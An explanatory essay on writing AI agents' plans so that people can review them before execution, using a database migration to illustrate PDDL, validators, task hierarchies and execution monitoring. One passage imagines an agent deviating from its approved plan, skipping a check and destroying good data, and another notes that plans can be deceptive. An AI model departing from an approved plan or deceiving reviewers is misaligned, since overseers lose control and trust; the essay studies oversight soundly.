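# Making AI plans inspectable before they are carried out

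## What a reviewer needs from a written plan

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, choosing the steps itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the usual cycle, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input. Many agents can write out the plan before acting on it, so that someone can correct or refuse it first. Software engineers, roboticists and researchers in automated planning have each built their own version of this, with plans written in anything from logical notation to a paragraph of English.

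A plan describes the steps a system intends to take towards a goal, and is made before the system acts. Execution covers the actions the system then takes and their results. The reviewer is the person who reads the plan and decides whether it may go ahead.

### A database move in five steps

Suppose a company wants its customer database on a new server and gives the job to an agent. The agent proposes the following:

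1. Stop writes to the customer database (1 minute).
2. Copy the database to the new server (40 minutes).
3. Check the copy (15 minutes).
4. Point the application to the new server, where writes resume (4 minutes).
5. Delete the old copy (5 minutes).

A write is any change to the stored records, such as a new order or a corrected address. While writes are off, the application can look things up but cannot save anything, and the company can tolerate this for at most 90 minutes. Steps 1 to 4 take 60 minutes. The deletion takes another 5, but it happens after writes have resumed, so it does not count against the limit.

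Even a plan this short lets a reviewer work out things it does not state. For instance, the half hour of slack does not cover a second attempt. If the check finds a fault and the agent has to repeat the copy and check, that adds 55 minutes, and writes stay off for 115 minutes in total. A reviewer who notices this can ask what the agent would do in that case before anyone touches the database.

### Goals, policies and logs

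The goal in this example is to move a customer database to the new server without losing data. Several different plans would achieve this. One could leave writes on during the copy and transfer the changes afterwards, while another could keep the old copy for a month. A reviewer who approves only the goal has in effect approved all of these plans, including those she would have rejected.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "intent compilation" for turning a purpose that people have only partly specified into documents that others can inspect and that bind execution. They separate closed worlds, where a means of checking the answer largely comes with the problem, from open ones, where it does not. The database move has some of each. A program can check whether the copy matches the original by comparing records, but somebody who knows the business has to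 judge whether an hour without new orders is acceptable on a Friday afternoon, and she can only do that if the interruption is described in the plan.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, a policy is written as π, and π(s) is the action it selects in state s (McGill University lecture slides, 2022). For the database, a policy might include "if the copy fails its check, copy again" and "if writes have been off for 80 minutes, turn them back on at the old server." Unlike the five-step plan, a policy covers what to do when things go wrong, but it contains no sequence of events. To learn from it what will happen tonight, a reviewer has to guess which situations will come up and trace the rule through them. The plan is far easier to read for this purpose, but it leaves out most situations.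 Mixed forms are common, such as a plan that contains an "if", so the difference between the two is a matter of degree.

A log also lists steps, but the system or its operators write it during or after execution. It might show that the copy took 52 minutes and that the check found three faulty records. A log is better evidence of what happened than any plan, but it comes too late to control at least step 5, because nobody can refuse a deletion that has already happened.

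*PROV-DM*, a standard from the web consortium W3C, is a data model for provenance, meaning records of how something came about and who was involved. It defines a plan as a set of actions or steps that one or more agents intend to take to achieve some goals. A record of an activity can name the person or program involved and, in a separate optional field, the plan they relied on. In one of the standard's examples, an operator and a designer both have a part in running a workflow, but the record links the plan only to the designer. A comment in the accompanying vocabulary, reproduced on Zazuko's *prov:Plan* page, says that keeping the plan on file helps to validate the recorded execution, deal with failed expectations and provide explanations. The comment places no requirements on what a plan looks like or contains, which is sensible for a record-keeping standard but not enough for a reviewer.

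### Why people want the plan in the open

One practical reason for a written plan is that a reviewer can read the agent's decisions all at once. An agent that asks permission for every action may ask dozens of times in one task, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to these requests.

Eric Drexler compares two ways of organising very capable AI. In the first, a single agent has its own goals, makes plans and carries them out, and its plan descriptions "may be internal and opaque". In the second, which he calls an open agency, generative models propose a range of plans on request, other models criticise and compare the proposals, and further systems carry out bounded tasks with a budget and a schedule. Plan descriptions in an open agency, he writes, are "externalized and interpretable". In his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose among the plans,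 with AI systems as their advisers, and he points out that institutions already handle large projects this way.

Drexler argues that when one system makes a plan and another carries it out, the plan can't exist only as activity inside the planner's neural network. It has to be available outside both systems, in a form that the second can interpret as actions. He says only that people may be able to interpret the plan too, "with caveats". A poorly explained plan, in his view, is a good candidate for rejection.

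In a later comment, Drexler says that interpretability matters more for proposals than for the processes that produce them. Models may exchange messages that no human can follow while they develop and test a design, provided that they end up with a set of concrete actions and an explanation that survives scrutiny. If this is right, the reviewer's job is much easier, because reading a document is much easier than reading a neural network.

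One commenter on the essay *The Open Agency Model* thought its contrast with single agents unfair, arguing that builders can have a single agent write out its plans too, and that it would be crazy to deploy one that did not. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports this point to some extent. It has a Plan Mode in which it shows its plan, waits for approval and then does the work itself. So the case for reviewing plans does not depend on dividing the AI into separate systems. Dividing it probably still helps, because a system that receives only the plan has little else to act on, whereas an agent that executes its own plan may act instead on other things it worked out along the way.

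The same commenter argued that engineers must look beyond the visible plan and examine the model's internal activity while it plans, for evidence that the plan is not deceptive. This objection is harder to answer, because a plausible plan can mislead its readers, and a reviewer could not tell from the five steps above whether the agent intended to follow them.

In another reply, a commenter calculated how little control reviewers have when they only choose among plans. If evaluators could read four billion proposals and pick the best, their choice would carry about 32 bits of information (2³² is roughly 4.3 billion), or 4 bytes. A proposal for an advanced task takes up kilobytes at least, so nearly everything in the winning plan would come from the planner. The commenter preferred repeated feedback, in which evaluators see the same four billion proposals in pairs and say which of each pair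 is better, providing two billion bits in total. These figures are deliberately unrealistic, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary reviews. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse a single plan supplies at most one bit, while one who can strike out step 5 and write "keep the old copy for a week" supplies much more, which is a reason to let reviewers edit plans.

Even when a plan is written in the open, someone still has to decide which facts it should show. Structured transparency, applied to plans, means showing chosen facts in a fixed form, such as how long each step takes and everything it deletes. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term for controlled information flows, in which set standards govern who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing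 dog can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

### Coverage, fidelity and comprehension

Whatever its format, a plan can let a reviewer down in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

**Coverage** is how fully the plan describes the agent's actions and their effects. Suppose a separate program backs up the customer database every night and looks for it on the old server. The plan does not mention this program. The reviewer understands all five steps perfectly and the agent carries them out exactly as written, but from that night on the company has no fresh backups.

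No plan covers everything, and planners do not aim for that. Nau (2025), in the lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, says that an actor cannot plan everything in advance, so its plans stay abstract and partial until it needs more detail. His example is a service robot that has to bring an object from another room. It can plan the broad steps beforehand, but it may learn only on the way which room the object is in and what kind of door it has to open. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) add in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook behind the slides, that acting involves deciding how to perform a task as circumstances change. Office tasks have similar unknowns. Anthropic describes an agent that is filing receipts from a business trip and finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap, but does not know what the cap is.

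Most of what a plan leaves out is harmless. For example, nobody reviewing the database move cares in what order the agent copies the tables. An omission does damage when the missing information would have changed the reviewer's decision, and it is hard for her to notice because nothing in the plan points to it. This also makes it hard to measure coverage, the share of all consequences that the plan lists, before execution. The listed consequences can be counted, but calculating the share requires a full list from another source.

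**Fidelity** is how closely execution follows what the plan states. Suppose the plan does include the backup program, and the reviewer again understands every line and approves the plan, which is safe as written. The copy runs slowly during the night, so the agent departs from the plan to stay within the 90 minutes. It skips the check and points the application to the new server straight away. Forty damaged records go into use, and step 5 then removes the only good version of them.

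A reviewer has reason to ask every time whether anything will enforce a language model's plan, because the model only produces text and cannot carry out the plan itself. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the model emits plans, rationales and requests to use tools, while an external runtime executes the tools and enforces permissions and recovery rules. The same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how engineers build that surrounding software, including its rules for retrying and stopping. Agents do depart from their plans, so approving a plan does not constrain what an agent does unless some part of the system holds execution to it.

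Checking fidelity requires a log as well as a plan, and the steps in one rarely match the entries in the other one to one. "Copy the database" is one step in the plan but may be thousands of entries in the log. *Semantic Modelling of Plans and Execution Traces of IoT Systems*, which deals with networks of connected devices, identifies this difference in level of detail as the difficulty and proposes a vocabulary, EP-Plan, that links each level of a plan to its own part of the log. An agent can also score well on fidelity because its plan is vague. Almost anything it does is compatible with the one-line plan "move the database", so high fidelity is of little use to the reviewer when the plan has poor coverage.

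**Comprehension** is how far a reviewer draws correct conclusions from the plan. Suppose an agent follows the five steps exactly, with the backup program added, but the reviewer is now a sales manager who thinks "stop writes" is a technical formality. She approves the move for noon on the busiest day of the month, and customers can't place orders for an hour. She didn't realize this would happen, even though the plan gives the steps at which writes stop and resume and the number of minutes between them.

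Asking a reviewer whether she understood the plan will not reveal a misunderstanding, because she would say yes. It is better to ask questions that the plan answers indirectly. Can a customer change her address half an hour after the work starts? (No.) If the new server breaks down the next morning, does the old one still hold the data? (No, step 5 has removed it.) A reviewer who has read the plan carefully but cannot answer these questions has not usefully reviewed it, and the plan's format may well be at fault.

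A plan meant to deceive has to do so in one of these same ways: it omits something, the agent does something other than what it says, or its wording leads the reader to a false conclusion. This helps in classifying a deception afterwards, but does not make one easier to spot in advance.

Improving one of the three can damage another. To avoid omissions like the missing backup program, an agent could expand the five steps into sixty, listing every table, password and network setting. Coverage would improve, but the deletion would now be on line 57, and a tired reviewer might not reach it.

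## Plans in a formal language: PDDL and task hierarchies

A program can check a sixty-line plan as reliably as a five-line one, provided the plan is in a language with an exact meaning and someone has written down what each action requires and changes. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, have worked on such languages since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). Today's standard planning language is still based on STRIPS.

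### Facts, actions and valid plans

STRIPS describes any moment as a set of facts, the state. A relevant fact that is not in the set counts as false. Before the database move starts, the state might be

{writes-on, data-on-old, app-on-old}

which means that customers can save changes, the old server holds the data, and the application uses the old server.

An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. STRIPS keeps the effects in two lists, an add list for facts that become true and a delete list for facts that become false. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, give the rule for carrying out an action *a* in a state *s*. The action is possible only if the state contains all its preconditions, prec(a) ⊆ s. The next state is then

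s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words, take out the facts on the delete list, put in the facts on the add list, and leave everything else as it was. Stopping writes, for example, requires writes-on, deletes it and adds writes-off. (The two need separate names because the simplest form of the language can only require a fact to be true, never false.)

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the state after the last action contains every fact in the goal.

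This works well because STRIPS omits many real-world complications. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) lists the assumptions of classical planning: nothing changes except through the planned actions, every action has a predictable result, and the planner can observe everything relevant. Under these assumptions, a copy operation cannot fail partway through.

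### The database move in PDDL

Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, in 1998, and it became the common notation in which researchers exchange planning problems and compare planners. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, explain its division into two files. The domain file describes the available actions, and the problem file gives the initial state and the goal, along with any objects involved. One domain file can serve many problems. For the database move it could look like this:

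```
(define (domain database-move)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:predicates (writes-on) (writes-off)
               (data-on-old) (data-on-new) (copy-checked)
               (app-on-old) (app-on-new))

  (:action stop-writes
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (writes-on)
    :effect (and (writes-off) (not (writes-on))))

  (:action copy-database
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (writes-off) (data-on-old))
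    :effect (data-on-new))

  (:action check-copy
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (writes-off) (data-on-old) (data-on-new))
    :effect (copy-checked))

  (:action switch-application
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (app-on-old) (copy-checked))
    :effect (and (app-on-new) (not (app-on-old))
                 (writes-on) (not (writes-off))))

  (:action delete-old-copy
    :parameters ()
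    :precondition (and (data-on-old) (app-on-new))
    :effect (not (data-on-old))))
```

The word "not" in an effect puts a fact on the delete list. The preconditions contain the rules that matter most to the company: copying needs writes to be off, switching needs a checked copy, and deleting needs the application to be on the new server. The problem file is shorter:

```
(define (problem tonight)
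  (:domain database-move)
  (:init (writes-on) (data-on-old) (app-on-old))
  (:goal (and (writes-on) (data-on-new) (app-on-new))))
```

This goal does not require the old copy to go, so a plan that stops after the switch would be valid too.

Real domain files mostly use variables. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a single "drive" action covers any vehicle and any two locations, and the planner fills in a truck, Rome and Paris. Domain files also follow McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice": they describe how the world behaves and give no hints on how to search for a plan. A reviewer can therefore use the same file to judge a plan from a planning program, a language model or a colleague.

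### Running the plan through a validator

A validator applies the next-state rule to one action after another. For the five-step plan it computes the following:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | writes-on, data-on-old, app-on-old |
| stop-writes | writes-on | writes-off, data-on-old, app-on-old |
| copy-database | writes-off, data-on-old | writes-off, data-on-old, data-on-new, app-on-old |
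| check-copy | writes-off, data-on-old, data-on-new | writes-off, data-on-old, data-on-new, copy-checked, app-on-old |
| switch-application | app-on-old, copy-checked | writes-on, data-on-old, data-on-new, copy-checked, app-on-new |
| delete-old-copy | data-on-old, app-on-new | writes-on, data-on-new, copy-checked, app-on-new |

Every precondition appears in the row above it, and the last state contains the three goal facts, so the plan is valid.

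Suppose the agent instead proposes to delete the old copy before it switches the application. The first three actions are still valid. The fourth, delete-old-copy, requires both data-on-old and app-on-new, but only data-on-old is in the state. The plan is therefore invalid, and the validator can report the action that failed and the missing fact.

If it ignored the failure and carried on, the deletion would remove data-on-old, both of the switch's preconditions would still hold, and the final state would be the same as in the valid plan. Only the precondition on the deletion rules out the invalid plan, so a reviewer who checked only whether the plan reaches the goal would see no difference between the two. But in the invalid plan, the application points to a server with no data for the four minutes of the switch, and there is nothing to go back to if the switch fails.

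VAL, the most widely known validator for PDDL, works on these principles. King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* explains that a user gives it a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans, and that it can advise on repairing a plan whose preconditions fail. For the reversed plan, the only remedy is to make app-on-new true before the deletion. Using the advice takes some judgement. In the page's example, Bob cannot read a book because it isn't open, and VAL suggests satisfying the precondition either by opening the book or by making it false that the book is worth reading.

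### Numbers and durations

The version above has no clock, so it cannot express the company's 90-minute limit. Fox and Long designed PDDL2.1 for a planning competition in 2002, partly to handle such cases. It allows numbers that actions can increase, decrease and compare. A modeller could add a counter, minutes-off, which each action before the switch increases by its own duration, and allow the four-minute switch only if the counter is at 86 or less. The validator would then do the sum that a careful reviewer did in her head every time it checks a plan. In the original plan, the counter is at 56 when the switch is due. If the agent has to repeat the copy and the check, the counter is at 111 and the validator rejects the switch.

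PDDL2.1 also gives actions a duration, with conditions at the start, at the end or throughout:

```
(:durative-action copy-database
  :parameters ()
  :duration (= ?duration 40)
  :condition (and
     (at start (and (writes-off) (data-on-old)))
     (over all (and (writes-off) (data-on-old))))
  :effect (at end (data-on-new)))
```

The "over all" line excludes plans in which writes resume 20 minutes into the copy. It applies between the start and end of the copy but not at either moment, which is why the start has its own condition. In the simpler language, each action happens in a single moment, so a modeller cannot describe writes resuming partway through the copy.

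A problem file can also contain a metric, a formula for comparing plans. Fox and Long point out that a metric can use only quantities that the domain file tracks. One of their domain files tracks fuel but not distance, so nobody can ask for the shortest route without changing the file. They also describe how a planner might add unnecessary refuelling stops because a metric rewards full tanks.

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a tool of the same name that checks PDDL plans, including those in which a quantity like battery charge changes continuously. The researchers used it in a space operations project where people wrote the plans, because some goals are political, secret or too changeable to put into any planning language. The planners used VAL to check whether their plan was executable and, if not, to find possible changes. VAL also has an option to assume that conditions too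 complex to verify hold and continue checking, which makes its result conditional on those assumptions. A reviewer should know whether this option was switched on.

### Checking a plan is much easier than finding one

A program can validate a basic PDDL plan in one pass, checking and updating a set of facts at each action, so the work grows roughly with the length of the plan. Fox and Long report that the organisers of the 2002 competition had about 5,000 plans to check.

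Finding a plan is harder. With *n* facts there are up to 2ⁿ states. The database model has 7 facts and 128 combinations, which a computer can search easily, but 30 facts give more than a billion. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any valid plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists assume, but have not proved, that they are harder than NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

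The first half of his argument shows that modest memory is enough. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state. For each one, it uses the same method to check whether each half of the plan can be done in at most N/2 steps. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so in the database model it has at most 127 steps, and seven halvings reduce the problem to single actions. The program needs to store only one halfway state per level and can reuse that memory for the next attempt, although the number of attempts is enormous.

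For the other half, Bylander shows that a planning problem can encode any computation that runs in limited memory, with an action for each transition the machine can make. Planning is therefore at least as hard as predicting what such a machine will do.

Deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The exact complexity is unknown when actions are limited to one of each, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether that case is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy when actions have no preconditions, but then the model can't rule out a plan that deletes the database first.

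Checking a plan is easier than finding one, and a plan's validity does not depend on where it came from. A company that doesn't trust its planner can therefore let a large, opaque system do the search and accept the result only if it passes a small validator. For some problems, though, even the shortest plan is exponentially long, and a single pass through it takes too long.

### Tasks and methods

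A valid plan can contain steps that serve no part of the goal, such as the deletion in the database move. If the domain file also had an action for sending the customer list to an outside contractor, a plan that included it would still pass, as long as the action's preconditions held and it left the goal facts unchanged.

Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) add a link between steps and their purposes. An HTN problem starts from a task to carry out, such as "move the database". Tasks are either primitive, which are ordinary actions with preconditions and effects, or compound, which must be broken down. A method is one permitted way of breaking a compound task into smaller tasks. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of someone on the way out of a building who can climb the stairs or take the elevator, which would be two methods for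 the same task. The planner uses methods to replace compound tasks until only actions remain, a process called decomposition. The resulting plan must be executable and must come from decomposing the original task.

The original PDDL included a notation for hierarchies, but Fox and Long say that planners of this kind differed too much for it to succeed. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, proposed a new extension of PDDL, restricted to features that many recent systems share. It adds tasks and methods to the domain file, and the problem file lists the tasks to carry out. As *HDDLGym* (2025) explains, a goal in the form of facts becomes optional. The database move needs three tasks:

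```
(:task move-database :parameters ())
(:task make-good-copy :parameters ())
(:task retire-old-server :parameters ())

(:method copy-switch-retire
  :parameters ()
  :task (move-database)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (make-good-copy)
                         (switch-application)
                         (retire-old-server)))

(:method copy-with-writes-off
  :parameters ()
  :task (make-good-copy)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (stop-writes)
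                         (copy-database)
                         (check-copy)))

(:method retire-by-deleting
  :parameters ()
  :task (retire-old-server)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (delete-old-copy)))
```

An auditor can see from this plan that delete-old-copy belongs to retire-old-server and plays no part in making the copy or switching the application. She can object to that one task, or ask for another method that keeps the old data for a week. She can also see that the message to the contractor doesn't belong in the plan, because no method produces it. However, Behnke and colleagues also consider a variant of HTN planning with task insertion, in which the planner may add actions that no method calls for and so could include the message.

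A compound task's name guarantees little about what the agent will do, because the modeller can attach any method to it. Some formalisms therefore give compound tasks preconditions and effects as well. *More than a Name*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses criteria for whether the methods carry out what the task is supposed to mean. The original HDDL also lacked PDDL's time and number features, so it could not express the 90-minute limit. According to *HDDL 2.1* (2023), which proposes adding these features, HDDL's designers left them out to make the language and its tools easier to develop.

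### Why the hierarchy is hard to reconstruct

Behnke and colleagues proved that the problem an auditor faces in deciding whether a flat list of actions follows from the company's tasks and methods is NP-complete. If someone supplies the right decomposition and says which of its steps corresponds to which action in the list, a program can verify both quickly. But no known method finds such a decomposition and matching quickly in every case.

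The difficulty is that the same action can come from several tasks, and assigning it to one task takes it away from the others. Their proof turns a known hard problem into an audit of this kind. Take a diagram with 5 points and 6 lines between them, and ask whether some 3 of the points touch every line. Now build a plan in which each point is an action, and each action occurs 6 times, for a total of 30 steps. The tasks are as follows:

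- 6 tasks, one per line, each of which needs one action from either end of its line.
- 2 blocking tasks, each of which uses up all 6 occurrences of some action.
- 12 filler tasks, each of which takes any one action.

These add up to 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 steps, so every step must be assigned to a task. The blocking tasks make two points unavailable, so each line must be matched with an action at one of its ends, chosen from the other three points. This is possible only if every line has an end at one of those three points. Anyone who could quickly trace the 30 steps back to their tasks could therefore solve the original puzzle, and the same construction works for diagrams of any size. None of the actions has preconditions or effects, so the only difficulty is working out which step belongs to which task.

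But Behnke and colleagues also found that a program can solve the problem in polynomial time if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, as in the database example. The problem is then much like parsing a sentence with a grammar. It becomes harder when tasks can overlap and their steps mix.

The planner should hand over its decomposition along with the plan and give each step an identifier that appears in both. Without identifiers, if the plan and the decomposition each contain ten steps called copy-table, someone has to work out which is which, and Behnke and colleagues show that this matching is also NP-complete. With identifiers, a program only has to compare names and ordering, which takes a number of tests that grows with the square of the plan's length. A company that wants auditable plans should require this information when the plan is made, when it is easy to record, because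 reconstructing it later could take a great deal of computation.

### Valid according to whom

A validator checks the plan only against the domain model, so it cannot detect where the model misdescribes the servers. If someone forgot to list app-on-new as a precondition of delete-old-copy, the reversed plan, which deletes the data before switching, would pass validation. If switch-application required data-on-new instead of copy-checked, which looks reasonable at a glance, a plan that skips checking the copy would also pass, and the agent could put damaged records into use.

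Even the correct file simplifies the world. Its check-copy action always produces copy-checked, so within the model no check can find a fault. The file also omits the nightly backup program, which looks for the database on the old server. Later versions of PDDL could describe this program, because they let a modeller enter facts that become true or false at known times, such as a shop's opening hours. But the modeller has to know about the program first, and no domain model lists every fact that could matter. A reviewer may also judge the plan against a different model from the one in the file, which the validator uses.

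A validator's approval is therefore strong evidence only that the plan is consistent with a written description of the world. Someone who knows the servers still has to check that description against them, and few of the people who approve database moves can read PDDL.

### Letting a language model write the PDDL

Language models have made it much easier to produce these files. In LLM+P, an early system from 2023, a language model turned an English description into a problem file, and a conventional planner then searched for a plan. A person still had to supply the domain file and an example. Newer systems are meant to write more of the PDDL. Their output is usually well formed, but it is much less certain to describe the task the person had in mind.

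The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 96% of generated PDDL was syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% was semantically correct on Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark that compares generated problems with reference versions. These figures come from older models. A gap remains in a more recent test, but its size depends heavily on the task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the correct domain file and had it write the problem file, allowing up to two attempts at repair. They accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL approved, and satisfied a second language model acting as critic. On Planetarium, with one worked example in the prompt, 58.3% of the files passed and 41.7% matched the reference. On problems with time and numbers, 73.3% passed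 and 6.7% matched.

The last pair of figures probably makes the translations look worse than they were. Rosa and colleagues stress that a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly, and their comparison is strict about details such as the exact formula for the metric. But they saw the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which are much stronger models than the gpt-4.1-mini used in their main experiments. Repair did not always help. In one group of problems it raised the acceptance rate slightly, from 40.0% to 41.7%, but the share that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% because the language model changed correct files to satisfy its critics.

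Results are far better when the model has less to write. Balyo and colleagues, who work at a company that tests video games, gave six models from 2025 the domain and the objects and asked them to translate only the goal. Employees wrote 90 goals in everyday English, half of which could not be expressed using the domain files. The models gave the right response in 92% to 96% of cases, and only one of the 540 responses contained invalid syntax.

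A validator cannot catch some of the models' remaining errors. Each model wrote a formal goal for between two and four of the 45 requests that it should have refused as inexpressible. A planner would then find a valid plan for something nobody had asked for. The same could happen with the database move. The company wants to move the database "without losing data", and none of the seven facts in the domain file can express that condition. A good translator would point this out, but a less careful one would write the goal shown earlier, which doesn't mention data loss, and the later steps would run without errors.

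The evidence so far suggests that using another language model to catch such mistakes is unreliable. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model looking for errors of meaning in PDDL domains was right 55.0% of the time, close to chance. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 unfaithful files, and 8 of the 12 it rejected were faithful. Both tests used models that are no longer the strongest, so today's critics may well do better, but that would need to be tested.

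Test descriptions are also often easier to translate than real requests. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, a program generates the English from the PDDL using fixed templates. The translator only has to reverse the templates, and it doesn't have to supply facts that a real user might leave out because they seem obvious.

The most convincing test runs the plans in a simulator instead of comparing files. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes both the domain and the problem file from English and revises them using a planner and VAL. Laule and colleagues ran the resulting plans in a separate simulator whose rules the agent was not given, and counted a plan as successful only if every action was possible there and the goal held at the end. PDDLCoder succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems, against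 at most 45.3% for their adaptations of earlier translators and 74.5% for language models that wrote plans directly. In one of the four test domains, a robot arm sorts rings on pegs. Laule and colleagues report that language models often produced plans there that moved a ring from underneath another. The English description had not mentioned that this is impossible, so the precondition was missing.

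The simulator caught such errors because somebody had already written down the correct rules of the puzzle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls the general problem circular because verifying a formal description requires another description already known to be correct. A company with a customer database rarely has such a description, so a person has to read what the language model wrote. In the database file, the reviewer has five short lists of preconditions to read and should start with the one for delete-old-copy.

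## Plans that state their assumptions, expected effects and budgets

The domain file shows what each action needs and changes, but the agent's five-line plan contains only actions and durations. The agent can add to each line its assumptions, the expected result and the latest time the step may start. Someone can then check the assumptions before the work begins, a monitoring program can compare the expected result with the actual one, and a time limit can end the work if it takes too long.

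Suppose the agent now knows about the nightly backup program and has already pointed it to the new server. Its annotated plan might look like this, with minutes counted from the start of step 1:

| Step | Assumption | Expected result | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop writes | Nobody has to save changes for an hour | A test write fails | |
| 2. Copy | The new server has enough space | Both servers hold the same number of records | Minute 31 |
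| 3. Check | Nothing changes either copy meanwhile | Every record matches | Minute 71 |
| 4. Switch | The application's password works on the new server | A test order appears on the new server | Minute 86 |
| 5. Delete | No other program reads the old server | The old server holds no customer records | None |

Writes are off for 60 of the permitted 90 minutes. The latest start times are worked out backwards from the 90-minute limit. The copy, check and switch take 59 minutes together, so the copy must begin by minute 31. If the copy crashes in the first half hour, the agent can start it again.

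### What the rest of the plan still needs

Researchers were attaching this kind of information to plans half a century ago. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the software for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made the plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. After each action, PLANEX had to determine whether the plan had worked so far, which part remained, and whether the robot could carry out that part from where it was. PLANEX could not work this out from a list of actions alone, so the researchers stored each plan in a format they called a triangle table.

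The table below covers the database move and omits unused facts. Each row lists the facts a step needs, and the columns show where those facts come from.

| Needed by | True at the start | From stop-writes | From copy | From check | From switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop writes | writes-on | | | | |
| 2. Copy | data-on-old | writes-off | | | |
| 3. Check | data-on-old | writes-off | data-on-new | | |
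| 4. Switch | app-on-old | | | copy-checked | |
| 5. Delete | data-on-old | | | | app-on-new |
| Goal | | | data-on-new | | app-on-new, writes-on |

The facts that must be true before a step are in that step's row and the rows below it, leaving out the columns of steps that have not happened yet. Fikes and his colleagues call this block of the table a kernel. Before the switch, the kernel contains app-on-old, copy-checked, data-on-old and data-on-new. The switch itself needs only app-on-old and copy-checked. The deletion needs data-on-old, and the goal needs data-on-new. If every fact in the kernel holds, the rest of the plan can reach the goal, provided the actions work as described.

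If the new server's disk fails just after the check, data-on-new becomes false, but both preconditions of the switch still hold. A monitor that tested only those preconditions would send customers to an empty server. A monitor that tested the whole kernel would detect the missing data.

PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and carries out the step for the first kernel that holds. It repeats this after every action. Once the failed disk was replaced, the kernels for the goal, the deletion, the switch and the check would all be false, but the one for the copy would hold, so PLANEX would copy the database again. If no kernel held, it would call STRIPS to make a new plan.

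The second copy exposes a mistake in the domain file. Once it finishes, data-on-new is true again, and copy-checked is still true from the first check. PLANEX would therefore go straight to the switch and put an unchecked copy into use. Adding copy-checked to the delete list of copy-database fixes this, because every new copy then needs a new check. The validator could not have revealed the mistake, because the plan it examined copies the database only once.

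Working backwards also lets PLANEX skip steps that have become unnecessary. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, had designed an earlier version to do this. In an imaginary example from the 1972 paper, a robot has to push a box under a window, climb on the box and close the window, but finds another box already under it. The stored plan has variables in place of particular boxes, so PLANEX can use the second box and carry on.

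In the database move, PLANEX would skip step 5, the deletion, because the goal does not require it. A company that wants the old data gone has to put that in the goal. The triangle table also shows a reviewer that nothing depends on the deletion, so she can ask why the agent included it.

Like the validator, PLANEX relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. Fikes and colleagues mention inaccurate sensors as one reason for monitoring execution. For the database, it matters a lot whether copy-checked enters the state because the checking program finished or because every record matched, so the annotated plan states expected results that a program can observe.

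### Causal links and the nightly report job

Every entry in the triangle table connects a step that produces a fact with a step that uses it. Austin Tate's planner NONLIN, built in the 1970s, recorded these connections, now called causal links, while it was still constructing the plan. For example, the link from copy-database to check-copy carries the fact data-on-new. A third step threatens this link if it would make the fact false and could happen between the two. The planner then has to move that step before copy-database or after check-copy.

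Causal links are most useful in partial-order planning, where the planner leaves steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. Suppose someone forgot to state that deletion requires app-on-new. The planner could at first put the deletion anywhere, but the deletion would threaten the links that supply data-on-old to the copy and the check. Those links begin at the start of the plan, so the deletion can't come before them and has to follow the check. It could still come before the switch, because that would break no link.

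The planner can discover this without trying every possible order, which saves a lot of work because ten unordered steps have 3,628,800 possible orders. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt credit this advantage to Tate's procedure and base a simpler algorithm on it. The links show a reviewer why each step is there and what would go wrong if she moved or removed it.

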